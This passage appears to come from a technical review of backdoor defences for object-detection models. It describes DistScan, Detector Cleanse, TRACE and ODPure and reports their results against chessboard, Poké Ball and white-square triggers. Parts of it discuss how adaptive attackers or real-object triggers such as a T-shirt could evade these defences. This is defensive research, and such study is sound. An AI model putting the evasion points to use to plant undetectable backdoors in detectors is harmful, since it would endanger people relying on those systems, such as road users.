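DistScan doesn't need the detector's weights, but it needs to know how often each class appeared in the training data. Someone who downloads a detector usually has to get those numbers from its publisher, who may be the attacker and could adjust them to match the shifted predictions. The whole-scene attacks are also extreme, because Wang and colleagues kept only models whose mAP on triggered images was below 0.05. A backdoor that hides one person in one T-shirt changes much less. Their triggers were software patterns such as chessboards, and they report no test with a real object. DistScan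 never uses the trigger, so using a real object as the trigger wouldn't in itself make a backdoor harder to find. Detection depends on how far the training shifted the detector's predictions on ordinary images.

### Flagging images at run time

An owner who can't scan a detector, perhaps because it runs on another company's server, can still check each image. Detector Cleanse, an early method from Chan and colleagues, blends features of clean objects into each detected box and flags the image if the class scores become unusually certain or uncertain. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) argues in its supplementary material that this method needs different criteria for different attacks, which a defender wouldn't know in advance.

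*Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* introduces TRACE, which makes two checks. The first faintly blends a series of unrelated backgrounds into the image and records how much each box's score changes. Detectors rely partly on context, so a real person's score might vary between 0.6 and 0.9. A false "person" created by a trigger depends on the trigger alone, so its score barely changes. TRACE therefore treats an unusually stable score as suspicious.

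Some ordinary objects are just as stable. A stop sign looks much the same everywhere, and the detector recognises it against almost any background. TRACE compares stable objects with a reference picture of their class and does not flag those that closely resemble it.

TRACE needs a second check for triggers that make objects disappear, because a missing box has no score to track. This check relies on the stop sign's stability, pasting one into the image at many positions in turn. In a clean image, the detector finds the sign nearly everywhere. Near a trigger that hides objects, it misses the sign, so the results vary more across positions. About 30 positions are enough to cover almost the whole image.

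The first check gives similar results in all three families. The researchers cut out a dog, a person and a trigger that the detectors had learned to classify as "person", and pasted each onto ten backgrounds. On YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN and DETR, only the trigger kept a high score on all ten. In a larger test with blended backgrounds on Faster R-CNN and DETR, the scores of cars, surfboards and people varied widely, while trigger scores hardly varied and stayed close to 1 on DETR. TRACE needs only the final boxes and scores, so it doesn't matter that DETR lacks NMS.

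TRACE did much worse when the trigger was two ordinary objects appearing together. Of its supplementary tests, this one comes closest to using real objects as triggers, because the objects were already in the photographs. The other attacks reuse the trigger patterns of the original studies on COCO, VOC and synthetic traffic signs. An umbrella over a person's head, the trigger in *CIS-BA*, would probably cause the same difficulty. The T-shirt might too, since a backdoor trained to hide people doesn't necessarily hide a stop sign pasted next to the wearer.

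An attacker who knows about TRACE can add a loss term that makes triggered objects vary as much as clean ones. In the reported tests, TRACE still detected the attack when this term had a small weight, and a large weight sharply lowered the attack success rate.

### Cleaning the image

*ODPure* (Zeng, Duan and colleagues, September 2026) tries to recover the correct detections from an image, because flagging the image doesn't identify the objects in it. ODPure makes 45 damaged copies of each image, using 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, noise and artificial snow, at three strengths. A diffusion model, which generates realistic image detail, then repairs each copy, and the detector runs on all 45. ODPure groups boxes of the same class that lie close together, discards groups with too few members (the minimum is set to ten), and keeps the highest-scoring box from each remaining group. The detector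 should still find a real car after most kinds of damage, whereas a trigger that works in only a few copies won't produce a large enough group.

The method needs no access to the detector beyond its output. Zeng and colleagues tested it on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, but not on a transformer. These are the success rates on COCO before and after cleaning:

| Attack | Trigger | YOLOv5: ASR before, after (%) | Faster R-CNN: ASR before, after (%) |
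|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification | Chessboard | 94.6, 1.5 | 91.9, 16.3 |
| Misclassification | Poké Ball picture | 95.4, 31.1 | 90.9, 34.9 |
| Misclassification | White square | 95.0, 62.3 | 91.1, 70.9 |
| Disappearance | Chessboard | 99.9, 25.4 | 81.7, 28.0 |
| Disappearance | Poké Ball picture | 99.5, 26.2 | 76.1, 21.3 |
| Disappearance | White square | 96.1, 56.4 | 86.6, 38.5 |

Misclassification was harder to remove from Faster R-CNN than from YOLOv5 with all three triggers, and the same was true on VOC. This may be partly because ODPure groups boxes separately for each class, so a false "person" label can survive next to the correct one if it appears in about ten of the 45 copies. Dunnett and colleagues found that Faster R-CNN is prone to giving an object both labels. Counting how many copies contain each label would test this explanation. Faster R-CNN usually had the lower disappearance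 rate after cleaning, but its rate was also lower before cleaning.

Most of the reduction in ASR comes from the repair step. Without it, the disappearance ASR on YOLOv5 was still 94.5% on COCO. With repair but only one kind of damage, a moderate blur, the ASR was 30%, close to the result with all 15 kinds. Cleaning had little effect on mAP for the chessboard trigger, and in several cases mAP ended slightly higher than a clean detector's, perhaps because merging 45 sets of boxes also corrects ordinary mistakes.

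The Poké Ball that Zeng and colleagues call a physical-world trigger is a half-transparent picture, 15 pixels wide, that software pastes into the image. They did not test a real object. A T-shirt could be difficult for the same reasons the white square seems to be. The square has no fine detail for blur or noise to destroy, and the diffusion model can treat what remains as part of the scene. A blue shirt is a large area of plain colour, and a blur that erases a 29-pixel chessboard would leave both the shirt and much of the bear recognisable.

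ODPure takes about 15 seconds per image on a single graphics card. This is too slow for use while driving, since a car at 80 km/h travels 333 metres in that time. Zeng and colleagues propose it for checking datasets and for safety audits, and they expect faster diffusion models to speed it up.
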